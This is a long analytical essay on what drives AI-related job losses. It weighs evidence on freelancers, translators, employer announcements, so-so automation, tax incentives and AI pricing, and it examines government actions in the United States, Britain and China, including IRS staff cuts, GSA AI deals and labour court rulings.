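Other American studies have reached differing results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that links exposure to AI with rising employment in a sector. It also cites one by Tucker that finds less hiring of young people in exposed industries after ChatGPT's release, though part of that trend may have begun earlier. Both findings may be right, because comparisons between whole sectors could easily miss a shift from junior to senior workers within them.

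### Prices for freelancers and translators

Prices are useful evidence because a cheaper substitute can reduce workers' pay before it reduces their number. English handloom weavers lost more than half their real pay while many were still weaving. Employees' wages adjust slowly, so the effect should be easier to see in freelance work, where client and worker agree a price for each job.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the freelance platform Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Compared with other freelancers, those in occupations exposed to AI got about 2 per cent fewer contracts a month and earned about 5 per cent less, so their earnings per contract must have fallen by about 3 per cent. This could mean that clients paid less for the same work, or that they gave the larger jobs to AI. The study covers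 only the first months after the release, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

*Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares areas of the United States and finds that translators' employment grew more slowly where use of Google Translate increased more. It estimates the loss at about 28,000 translator jobs that would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, over four in ten translators said generative AI had reduced their income. The true share may be lower, because people who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such a survey.

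These findings support the technological explanation better than the studies of employees do, since a client choosing between a freelancer and a program pays directly for the result. But a lower price for human translation doesn't prove that the machine's work is as good. Some clients accept a worse translation because it costs almost nothing, which benefits them but isn't technical superiority in the strict sense.

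### Why better AI and few lost jobs fit two explanations

AI has become far more capable, but measured job losses remain small. One explanation is that AI could already do much of the work more cheaply, but most employers haven't reorganised around it yet. The other is that employers do use AI but it replaces few people, because it handles only some of workers' tasks or because lower costs bring in more work.

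A national total of job losses can't show whether AI has a small effect at every firm or a large effect at the firms that have fully adopted it so far. Suppose AI eliminates 10 per cent of jobs at firms that use it fully, and those firms employ a fifth of all workers. The economy has lost 2 per cent of its jobs, the same as if every firm used AI fully and each lost 2 per cent. But in the first case another 8 per cent will go as the remaining firms adopt AI fully, while in the second the losses are over unless AI improves.

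There is good evidence for slow adoption. The US Census Bureau's survey, the most conservative of the surveys SIEPR reviews, finds that about 20 per cent of firms use AI, and most of those use it in only one or two parts of the business. Only 5 per cent report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. Companies invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the returns became visible only in the late 1990s, after companies had bought new software, retrained staff and changed how they worked. Mechanised cotton spinning took even longer to displace workers in India. British spinners were using large mules by the 1790s, but most of India's hand spinners lost their work after 1860.

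The evidence that displacement has been weak comes from places that have already adopted AI. The Danish workers who used chatbots kept their jobs, hours and pay. Software development is one of the most exposed occupations, yet SIEPR reports that online job advertisements for developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026. We would expect this if cheaper software led companies to order more of it. The growth in advertisements doesn't mean that the new jobs went to beginners.

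Both explanations may be right, for different kinds of work. They also depend on how good AI is, which is changing quickly. In the invented example, an AI that succeeds 20 per cent of the time at $4 an attempt displaces nobody, because using it costs more than paying the person. Above a 28 per cent success rate, it becomes worth using. Employment studies can't detect an effect before that point, and a steady rise in test scores could lead to sudden job losses in one occupation after another as each reaches its own threshold. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, when most AI systems still could not have reached the threshold for work that takes a person several hours.

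## The case that employers and market structure drive AI job losses

An employer can cut jobs before AI is cheaper than its staff because it expects AI to improve. It can also cut them because a machine that works no better lets it keep money that used to go into wages. Economists such as Acemoglu and Johnson emphasize such choices. In their view, AI job losses depend on who decides and who keeps the savings, as well as on what the software can do.

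In AI washing, a company that has hired too many people or is losing customers can describe its layoffs as a reorganisation around AI, even if it doesn't use any. This sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake.

### What employers tell the public and the state

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Based on the totals in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), cuts for all other reasons fell by about half over the same period, from about 1,116,000 to 550,000.

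Employers attributed 28 per cent of the job cuts they announced in November to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That is about 21,000 jobs, after three quiet months, and some of the cuts may never happen. In the same month, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts. One company's plan for the next four years may therefore make up most of November's AI figure.

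The number of layoffs attributed to AI is also small. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even if every attribution were accurate, AI would account for less than 1 per cent of this year's layoffs.

New York requires large employers to file a WARN notice before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none blamed AI or automation. If one company in twenty had been willing to tick the box, the probability that none of 160 would do so by chance is less than 1 in 3,000.

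Company accounts fall between these extremes. *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026), an analysis of annual reports by the workforce-planning software company Orgvue, finds that AI contributed to less than 10 per cent of restructurings. Employers seem to name AI less often when a false statement could get them into legal trouble, as we would expect if some of the public announcements were AI washing. But they may also leave the New York box empty because ticking it could draw attention from unions and lawmakers. An employment lawyer told Giella that employers still lack clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

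*Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which only 1 per cent of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason for losing their jobs, though workers often don't know why their employer chose to lay them off. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, blamed the technology industry's 2025 cuts on over-hiring as well as AI.

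### Cutting staff before the AI works

Many employers who cite AI when they cut staff are telling the truth. They expect AI to do the work later, and workers lose their jobs because of that expectation, whether or not it turns out to be right.

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries for the Return on AI Institute. *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that only 2 per cent of the executives' organisations had made large cuts tied to AI they were actually using. *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* (HCAMag) reports that 60 per cent had cut staff in anticipation of AI. The institute advertised the two figures as a ratio of thirty to one.

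That ratio compares cuts of any size with large cuts only. In a *Harvard Business Review* article in January 2026, Davenport and Srinivasan reported that 39 per cent had made low-to-moderate cuts in anticipation of AI and 21 per cent had made large ones. The ratio for large cuts alone is still about ten to one.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger survey from the same winter, of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90 per cent said AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. Central banks helped to run it, recruited most of the executives by telephone and did not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues warn that in paid online surveys of executives, as many as 80 per cent of respondents may be impostors.

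Their results therefore better reflect the ordinary firm. But they could miss large cuts at a few big employers, and S&P Global reports that large enterprises' answers have shifted towards job losses over the past year. A revised version of the paper, which Orrell (2026) summarises in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, still finds a net effect close to zero, although 78 per cent of firms now use AI.

Executives have also expected more cuts than they made. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14 per cent then saw a reduction, while 39 per cent expect one in the coming year. Some of the new forecast may repeat the earlier overestimate, but AI has also improved a great deal since 2025.

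Most of the decline in young workers' employment in the payroll data came from reduced hiring, so a hiring freeze in anticipation of AI would look just like AI replacing beginners.

Some employers have reversed their cuts. HCAMag cites a Careerminds survey in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25 to 50 per cent of the roles they cut, and another 35.6 per cent had rehired for more than half. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality and that Klarna would recruit people again.

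### Machines that are barely better than workers

A lasting job cut doesn't prove that AI does the work well. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), describe "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers they replace. Automated customer service is a typical example.

Automation takes tasks from workers, but it also lowers costs, and customers or owners create jobs when they spend the savings on other things. Suppose people do 1,000 tasks at $50 each. An AI system that does them for $48 each saves $2,000, enough to pay people for 40 tasks elsewhere. A system that does them for $20 each saves $30,000, enough to pay for 600. Both displace the same workers, but the better technology creates far more new work. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, mediocre AI is worse for workers than excellent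 AI, at least while there are still tasks that people do better.

The same economists explain in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024) why firms might replace workers with a machine that costs more than their labour is worth elsewhere. Some workers earn more than they could in another job, for example because they have a union or because their employer pays extra to keep them. If a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, the firm might replace them with a machine that does the work for $27.

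employer's gain = $30 − $27 = $3

worker's loss = $30 − $20 = $10

combined result = $3 − $10 = −$7

The employer buys the machine because it costs $27 for each hour of labour it replaces, $3 less than the worker's wage. But the hour of labour it frees is worth only $20 elsewhere, and the worker loses a $10 wage premium. The employer keeps $3 of that premium, and the other $7 goes towards the cost of the machine.

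Firms save most by automating the jobs with the highest wage premiums, so this kind of automation is likely to be common. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that it cancelled out 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The estimate depends on the premiums being pure extra pay. If they made people work harder or stay longer, removing them would hurt the employer too.

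So far this theory fits the evidence on AI badly. It predicts that experienced workers would lose their jobs first, because they are more likely to earn a wage premium. In the American payroll data, employment weakened among young workers but mostly not among older ones. Employers save little premium by cutting beginners' jobs, so cheap AI or a general hiring freeze better explains this pattern.

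### Taxes that favour equipment

Taxes can also lead employers to replace workers with machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimate that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25.5 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose a job costs $40 before tax if a person does it and $44 if a machine does. With tax at 25.5 per cent on the person and 5 per cent on the machine, the costs become $50.20 and $46.20, so the employer chooses the machine although it uses more resources. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best one in their model would raise employment by about 4 per cent.

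The 2017 reform let firms deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the year they bought it. This allowance started to shrink in 2023, but a law passed in July 2025 restored it permanently. The same law restored the immediate deduction of domestic research costs, including software development.

The allowance probably has only a modest direct effect on AI adoption. At a corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting a $100 server immediately saves $21. If the owner had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the saving would be worth about $18.40 at an interest rate of 7 per cent, so the allowance is worth about $2.60. A company that rents AI by subscription gets no new benefit, because it could already deduct the subscription at once, just as it deducts wages. The data centre's owner gets the allowance, and the customer benefits only if it leads to a lower price.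 The customer does avoid payroll tax, which costs American employers 7.65 per cent of most wages. Differences of this size matter when AI and a person cost nearly the same, as with so-so automation, but not when AI costs a fifth as much.

### AI sold below cost or in a bundle

An AI company trying to win customers may charge less than its service costs to run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it so much. In the earlier example, AI at $4 an attempt cut the average cost of a $50 task to $34. If each attempt cost the AI company $20 to run, the full average cost would be $50, the same as paying a person. The employer would still save $16 a task, but at the expense of the AI company's investors.

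Bundling can have a similar effect. Until January 2025, a business on Google's standard office software plan paid $12 a month per user, plus $20 for AI features. Google then included the AI in the plan and charged $14 for both. Once a company has paid for the bundle, another AI attempt costs it nothing. In the same example, where checking costs $10, the AI is then worth trying if it succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when each attempt costs $4. A manager may therefore use the bundled AI for work that a better system, or a person, would do more cheaply overall.

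Low prices can't explain all AI adoption. Tinkoff and colleagues find that about one in five organisations limit their use of AI because of its running costs. But an employer that dismisses its staff while AI is cheap may find it hard to rebuild the team if prices rise.

### When workers have few other employers

Monopsony can both encourage and discourage automation. It encourages automation when hiring another worker means raising everyone's pay. Suppose an employer has 100 workers at $20 an hour and must raise everyone's pay by 4 cents to attract one more. The new worker costs $20.04 plus $4 in raises for the others, or $24.04 an hour. The employer will prefer a machine that costs $22 an hour, even though someone would have taken the job for $20.04. Azar, Berry and Marinescu, in *Estimating Labor Market Power* (2022), find that a 1 per cent pay rise attracts about 4.8 per cent more workers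 to an American employer, about the same response as in this example.

On the other hand, a monopsonist already pays low wages, so it saves less by replacing its workers. Monopsony could therefore raise or lower the number of jobs AI replaces. It more clearly hurts those who lose their jobs, because they have few other employers to turn to and will have to accept a larger pay cut.

### Pressure from investors and rivals

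Company boards and shareholders may reward cuts before anyone knows whether the AI works. *Inside the C-suite*, a survey of business leaders, finds that those most ready to cut jobs for AI report real pressure from their boards to invest in it, and 54 per cent of them measure AI's return by the fall in payroll costs. By that measure any layoff looks like a success, even if the work is done badly afterwards. When the payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it was cutting nearly half its staff and cited AI, its share price jumped, though investors may have been reacting partly to the quarterly results it published at the same time.

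Rivals can also push each other into job cuts that hurt them all. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model this in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, many of whom are their own workers. Replacing one worker with AI saves a firm $10,000 a year, but the worker spends less, which costs the ten firms a combined $15,000 in profit. The firm that made the cut bears only $1,500 of this loss, so it gains $8,500. If all ten firms replace one worker each, every firm saves $10,000 but loses $15,000. A single firm with no rivals would bear the whole loss and keep the worker, so in this model more competition leads to more automation.

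The result depends on the lost spending not being replaced. Dismissed workers who find new jobs start spending again, and owners may spend or invest what they save. American unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, so there is no sign yet that AI has displaced people faster than other employers can hire them. The model is better read as a warning about what could happen if AI replaced workers much more quickly.

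### What the weavers' pay depended on

Acemoglu and Johnson use the English handloom weavers to argue that higher productivity raises wages only if the new technology creates new tasks for workers or other industries hire more of them, and only if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Following the historian E. P. Thompson, they also point out that the factories closely supervised people who had controlled their own working day. They worry that AI could make work worse in the same way for those who keep their jobs.

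The timing of the weavers' losses suggests that bargaining power mattered more than the phrase "displaced by the power loom" implies. Edward Baines's *History of the Cotton Manufacture* (1835) puts the number of power looms in Britain at 2,400 in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. There were roughly a quarter of a million handloom weavers, so even if each power loom did the work of three of them, power looms made only about a sixth as much cloth as handlooms in 1820. Yet by then the weavers' real pay had already fallen by more than half since 1806.

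Most of that fall must have had other causes. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and soldiers returning from the wars after 1815 added to the number of people looking for work. Weavers asked for a legal minimum wage, but Parliament rejected the bill in 1808. The oversupply of weavers would have lowered pay even if unions had been legal, but without unions employers could cut rates freely. The power loom then destroyed a trade that was already badly paid.

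Freelance translators and illustrators may be in a similar position today. Many people can enter these trades, and most freelancers negotiate alone, so a client can use even a mediocre AI system as a reason to offer lower rates.

### Does competition punish bad automation?

The standard reply is that an employer who replaces good workers with bad machines will lose customers, and the workers it dismissed, to its competitors until it either changes course or shrinks. Klarna's return to hiring fits this account, and the Careerminds survey suggests that such reversals are common.

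The punishment is hard to see in data on returns, though. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. About 80 per cent of those trying or using what it calls autonomous business technology had cut staff. The rate was nearly the same among companies with high returns from the technology as among those with small or negative returns. We would expect the rates to differ if cutting staff generally helped or hurt returns. However, the survey covers only one point in time, and competition may need longer to affect returns.

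A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) reports that layoffs attributed to AI make employees think worse of it, and that firms whose employees dislike AI gain less productivity from using it. The evidence comes from employee reviews, company accounts and layoff announcements. Troubled firms may both lay people off and have unhappy staff for other reasons, so the layoffs may not explain the employees' attitudes.

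Employers also have to recognise a mistake before they can correct it. Tom's Hardware cites an Oliver Wyman survey in which 53 per cent of chief executives said it was too early to judge the return on AI, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Bombay's cotton mills employed too many workers per machine for decades, and most did not change even though they lost markets to Japan.

Competition is a good remedy for AI washing and premature cuts because these eventually cost the employer money. It doesn't work against automation that is profitable for the employer but wasteful overall. In the $27 machine example, a rival that kept its $30 workers would have higher costs and might lose customers, so competition would push employers to adopt the machine. The same applies when taxes or below-cost prices make AI look cheaper than it is.

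Even when employers reverse a bad decision, market pressure may not be the reason. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union said calls were rising and took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted the jobs were not redundant and let the workers stay.

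## The case that state power drives AI job losses

The Commonwealth Bank backed down in a dispute before a public tribunal, and governments affect who loses work to AI in many other ways. They employ millions of people, buy software for them, set targets for the spread of AI and make the laws on copyright and dismissal. People who blame state power for AI job losses can find examples in all of these roles, but only some involve political coercion, since a government that buys chatbots at a discount isn't forcing anyone to accept them.

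### The American staff cuts of 2025

The US government cut its civilian workforce by more than a tenth in about a year. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, counts nearly 378,000 people leaving 22 major agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 joining. By January 2026 these agencies had nearly 256,000 fewer staff than in December 2024. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by about 1 per cent and the Department of Education by more than 45 per cent.

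The agencies were following presidential orders to shrink, and those orders did not require them to show that software could do the work. Later, in August 2025, when many of the departing staff had already agreed to go, the government's chief information officer hoped that AI could make up for some of the losses.

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), lost 31,000 people in 2025, or 28 per cent of its staff, according to Chen (2026) in *The Trump administration's IRS cuts undermined filing season performance*. They included people who were building its AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the IRS had 126 AI projects in June 2025, 77 of them still in development. One research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. Another team, under the chief technology officer, had lost half its staff and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 AI projects. Government rules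 allowed no more than one new hire for every four departures, so replacing the research unit's 63 employees would have required 252 other people to leave.

Service got worse, by the measures that Chen collects.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to staff that the IRS answered | 70% (2025 season) | 56% (2026 season) |
| Average wait to reach a person | 8 minutes (2025 season) | 14 minutes (2026 season) |
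| Time to process a paper return | 27 days (fiscal 2024) | 36 days (fiscal 2025) |

The IRS began rehiring in August 2025, with approval for about 5,400 people, roughly half the number its taxpayer services division had lost. By 1 January it had hired only about 57 of the 1,900 return processors it wanted, or 3 per cent. It then moved around 1,200 computing and personnel staff to tax returns and phone support, and hundreds of them failed their first certification exams. The IRS would not have needed these workers if AI had taken over the work.

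Yet the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), from the IRS's internal watchdog, calls the filing season largely successful, with nearly 139 million returns processed. ABC News' *IRS did better than expected in tax season after slashing staff* (2026) reports that the watchdog partly credited automation. Chen thinks electronic filing, which the IRS has been improving since 1986, is a key reason most people had no trouble. Chatbots and voice bots were also already in use, and The Washington Times (2026) reports 25 million sessions with them in the 2025 season, before most of the departing phone staff had left.

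Automation therefore handled the simple cases, as it had for years, and the people who needed to speak to a person suffered most. The IRS answered 34 per cent of calls on its compliance lines and 19 per cent on its line for victims of identity theft. Its chief told Congress that he felt good about staffing, but he also acknowledged that nobody had assessed how effective the workforce was after the cuts (Government Executive, 2026).

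Whether the cuts were coercive depends partly on how people left. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) gives the personnel office's count of 317,000 departures, about 24,000 of them involuntary. GAO's total is higher, perhaps because it treats temporary staff differently. About 154,000 people accepted an offer to resign but stay on the payroll for some months, according to FedManager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. In *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*, CBPP, a research group critical of the cuts, describes "pressure campaigns" alongside the incentives and firings.

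Both descriptions can be accurate. Someone who resigns because they expect to lose the job anyway has not chosen freely, but private employers use the same tactic, so calling all these departures coerced would stretch the word. "Coerced" fits the taxpayers better, because they can't take their tax return to a different IRS the way a customer who dislikes a bank's voice bot can change banks.

### Britain's rule on officials' time

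In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that no official should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Read literally, this is a sensible test of technical superiority, but someone has to compare the tools with the officials, and early comparisons gave conflicting results.

In a government trial, 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 per cent of a working day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a separate trial and found no evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive.

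The government published both results after it had decided to cut departments' administration budgets by 15 per cent by 2030. Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, expected about 10,000 jobs to go. A department that has to meet this target will cut posts whether or not Copilot works, and will have a strong reason to say that it works. The pressure comes from a tight budget rather than coercion, and the jobs would go even if Starmer had never mentioned AI.

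### A dollar an agency

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole US government. In August 2025, under a programme called OneGov, it agreed prices of $1 per agency with OpenAI, $1 with Anthropic and 47 cents with Google (Token Runner, *A Dollar a Year*, 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic deals have since been replaced by prices based on use.

| | Price from August 2025 | What followed |
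|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1, to 30 September 2026 | Half price on usage, to the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1, to 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage |
| Google | $0.47, to 15 November 2026 | Same price, to 28 February 2027 |

Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, cites GSA's claim that AI tools account for $1.4 billion of OneGov's savings, for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. GSA measures these savings against list prices, so agencies saved the full amount only if they would otherwise have bought all the software at those prices. If they would have bought only a tenth of it, the saving was $140 million. Either figure is a saving on software, not evidence that the tools replaced any staff.

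Cheap introductory offers can leave a buyer dependent. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that agencies are contending with their reliance on promotional prices. Wilkinson also cites Gartner, which says usage pricing makes costs hard to predict because sellers don't make clear how they count and bill usage, and Forrester, which warns that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the deals to the "free" upgrades that technology companies gave agencies after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s.

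"Coercion" is too strong a word for this. The companies chose to sell at these prices for the same commercial reasons that lead them to undercharge private customers, and agencies were free not to use the software. GSA does have unusual power because it negotiates for so many users, but it uses that power to hold down what AI companies earn, which is closer to monopsony.

### The rules for buying AI

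In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it, to replace stricter versions from the Biden administration. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. In White House (2025), an official said the memoranda would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". The memoranda make AI easier to adopt but don't order any agency to replace its staff.

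Judging by OMB's list, nothing had replaced the April memoranda by late June 2026, but the government has added to them. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB told agencies to include political neutrality terms in their language model contracts. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. GSA then wrote its own contract clause, effective from 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA dropped most of the wording about "unbiased" AI after complaints. The new clause requires reasonable efforts to make a model factual and lets the government stop using the model at any time.

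Individual departments have gone further, both in requiring staff to use AI and in making it harder to buy. In August 2025 the Treasury's chief information officer ordered all its computing staff to start using approved AI tools immediately. The Treasury had also begun to require Secretary-level approval for every new contract. GAO reports that the IRS, which is part of the Treasury, could then renew the licences behind several of its AI projects for only six months at a time, and that it cancelled a contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it.

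A company that refuses the government's terms takes an ordinary commercial risk of losing a customer, but being punished for refusing is different. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company insisted on limits to the military use of its models. Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon in court. If Transformer's account is right, the government's response was coercion, although the target was an AI company and not the workers AI might displace.

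### China's targets and its courts

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The plan aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. No other large country has set a similar target. The plan also tells officials to assess the risk to jobs and to steer investment towards uses of AI that create them.

The plan does not give private firms individual quotas, so Beijing is not forcing them to replace their workers. It probably has more influence over local officials and the managers of state-owned companies, whose careers depend on meeting the government's goals. The target is for how widely people use AI, so a manager can meet it by installing software that does nothing useful. AI was also spreading quickly before the plan existed. According to official figures, the number of people using generative AI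 in China rose from 249 million at the end of 2024 to 515 million in June 2025.

Chinese tribunals have made it more expensive to dismiss workers because of AI. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a worker named Liu, who had collected map data for a company since 2009. The company switched to automated collection, closed Liu's department and ended the contract, citing a provision of China's Labour Contract Law that allows dismissal after a major change in objective circumstances. The arbitrators rejected this argument because the company had chosen to adopt AI, so the change was one it could have foreseen and prevented.

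A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in a case made public in April 2026. The worker, Zhou, checked the output of AI models for 25,000 yuan a month. When the models needed less checking, the employer offered another post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed Zhou for refusing it. The court found the dismissal unlawful.

These rulings slow automation but don't prevent it. Severance in China is normally a month's pay for each year worked, and the penalty for unlawful dismissal is double that. If a worker with ten years' service earns 10,000 yuan a month and an AI system would cost 6,000 yuan a month, the employer saves 4,000 yuan a month by replacing the worker.

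lawful dismissal: 100,000 ÷ 4,000 = 25 months to recover the cost

unlawful dismissal: 200,000 ÷ 4,000 = 50 months

The rule discourages premature job cuts more than well-founded ones. An employer who expects to use the system for ten years will still buy it, while one who is guessing that AI will be good enough next year may wait. Because employers are buyers of labour, the rule counts as coercion under the definition used here, though it is coercion in the workers' favour.

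### Copyright, state laws and unions

AI models learn from text and pictures that people made, and the law determines whether AI companies have to pay for them. American rulings in 2025 were mixed. In February a judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal cases to build a rival research tool. In June a judge in California held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge found for Meta, mainly because the writers who sued had offered little evidence that AI would damage the market for their books. In November a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics.

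Rulings that let companies train AI on authors' work without permission come closer to coercion than a discount does, because the authors can't refuse. But the law has to settle the question, and letting authors block training would impose an unwanted outcome on AI companies instead. The effect on jobs is also easy to exaggerate, since a translator whose work helped to train a translation model would be better off with a licence fee, but clients would still have the model.

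American states have passed their own AI laws, some of which reserve work for people. In August 2025, for example, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. The House of Representatives had voted in May 2025 to stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

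Striking down the Illinois law would remove a barrier that had protected human therapists, but it would not force anyone to use an AI one. The dispute over India's cotton tariffs also raised the question of whether a government that declines to protect workers is using its power against them. Unlike Indian weavers, who had no say in British trade policy, therapists in Illinois can vote in federal elections.

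The clearest American case of coercion against workers concerns union contracts. In March 2025 Trump ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies, citing national security. Private employers can't cancel a union contract in this way. Federal agencies can decline to negotiate with unions about new technology, but they must negotiate about how to treat the staff it harms. Workers without a contract lose that protection. The courts have resisted, and Government Executive reported in August 2026 that a judge had, for the third time since March, blocked the Department of Veterans Affairs from cancelling its contract with the largest federal union. There is no good evidence yet that any agency ended its contracts to bring in AI.

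### When the state holds AI back

The most forceful American intervention in AI in 2026 took models away from employers. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI systems. The order directed the security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can hack, and to design a process through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model is covered (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*).

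Ten days later the government acted without the voluntary process. The Commerce Department used its separate export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the public version. The models came back on 1 July. In the meantime, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports, OpenAI had agreed under pressure to release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

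Commentators with quite different politics see this as de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Transformer's writer doubts that the model really alarmed officials and suspects that they were continuing their feud with Anthropic.

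The withdrawal counts as coercion, since neither Anthropic nor its customers would have agreed to it. But it did very little to protect jobs. The government's stated concern was security, older models stayed on sale, and the withdrawal lasted 19 days. The length of task that AI can finish, as measured by METR, doubles about every 3.6 months, so 19 days is about a sixth of the doubling time. Restrictions would have to last much longer or cover much more to affect employment noticeably. The Illinois ban probably protects more work than the withdrawal did, at least for therapists.

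### Would the change have come anyway?

Governments may be buying AI because it works, as private firms do. On this view, a mandate or a discount only speeds up a change that was already coming, and decent evidence supports this. The IRS listed 10 AI projects in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Part of the increase came from better record-keeping, but the agency started 84 of the 126 in those three years, mostly before the staff cuts and under the stricter Biden rules. The evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young workers comes mainly from private employers, which no government ordered to adopt it.

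This is a good reason to doubt that state power is the main cause of AI job losses so far, but it doesn't show that the government's AI works. GAO found that more than a quarter of the IRS's entries did not state the project's expected benefit. An agency can buy software because it is fashionable or nearly free, and unlike a private firm, it won't lose customers if the software is bad.

Speeding up a change can also do serious harm. If a mandate brings a job loss forward by five years, a 58-year-old who planned to retire at 63 loses the rest of their career. A 30-year-old also loses years of pay but has longer to recover.

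Service quality is the most direct test of whether AI was ready. If it was ready, agencies that cut staff and adopted AI should maintain their service without rehiring. The IRS did not do so in 2026. One agency is weak evidence for a general conclusion, but staff cuts ranged from 1 to over 45 per cent across the government, so it should be possible to compare agencies that relied heavily on AI with agencies that made similar cuts without it.

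Error rates need a more careful comparison because the agency often doesn't pay for its own mistakes. When a chatbot gives a taxpayer the wrong answer, the taxpayer pays the penalty or spends hours on the phone. An agency that counts only its own costs could find AI cheaper than staff even when it is more expensive for the public. A fair comparison would give the same cases to staff and to AI, and include the money and time everyone loses to errors.

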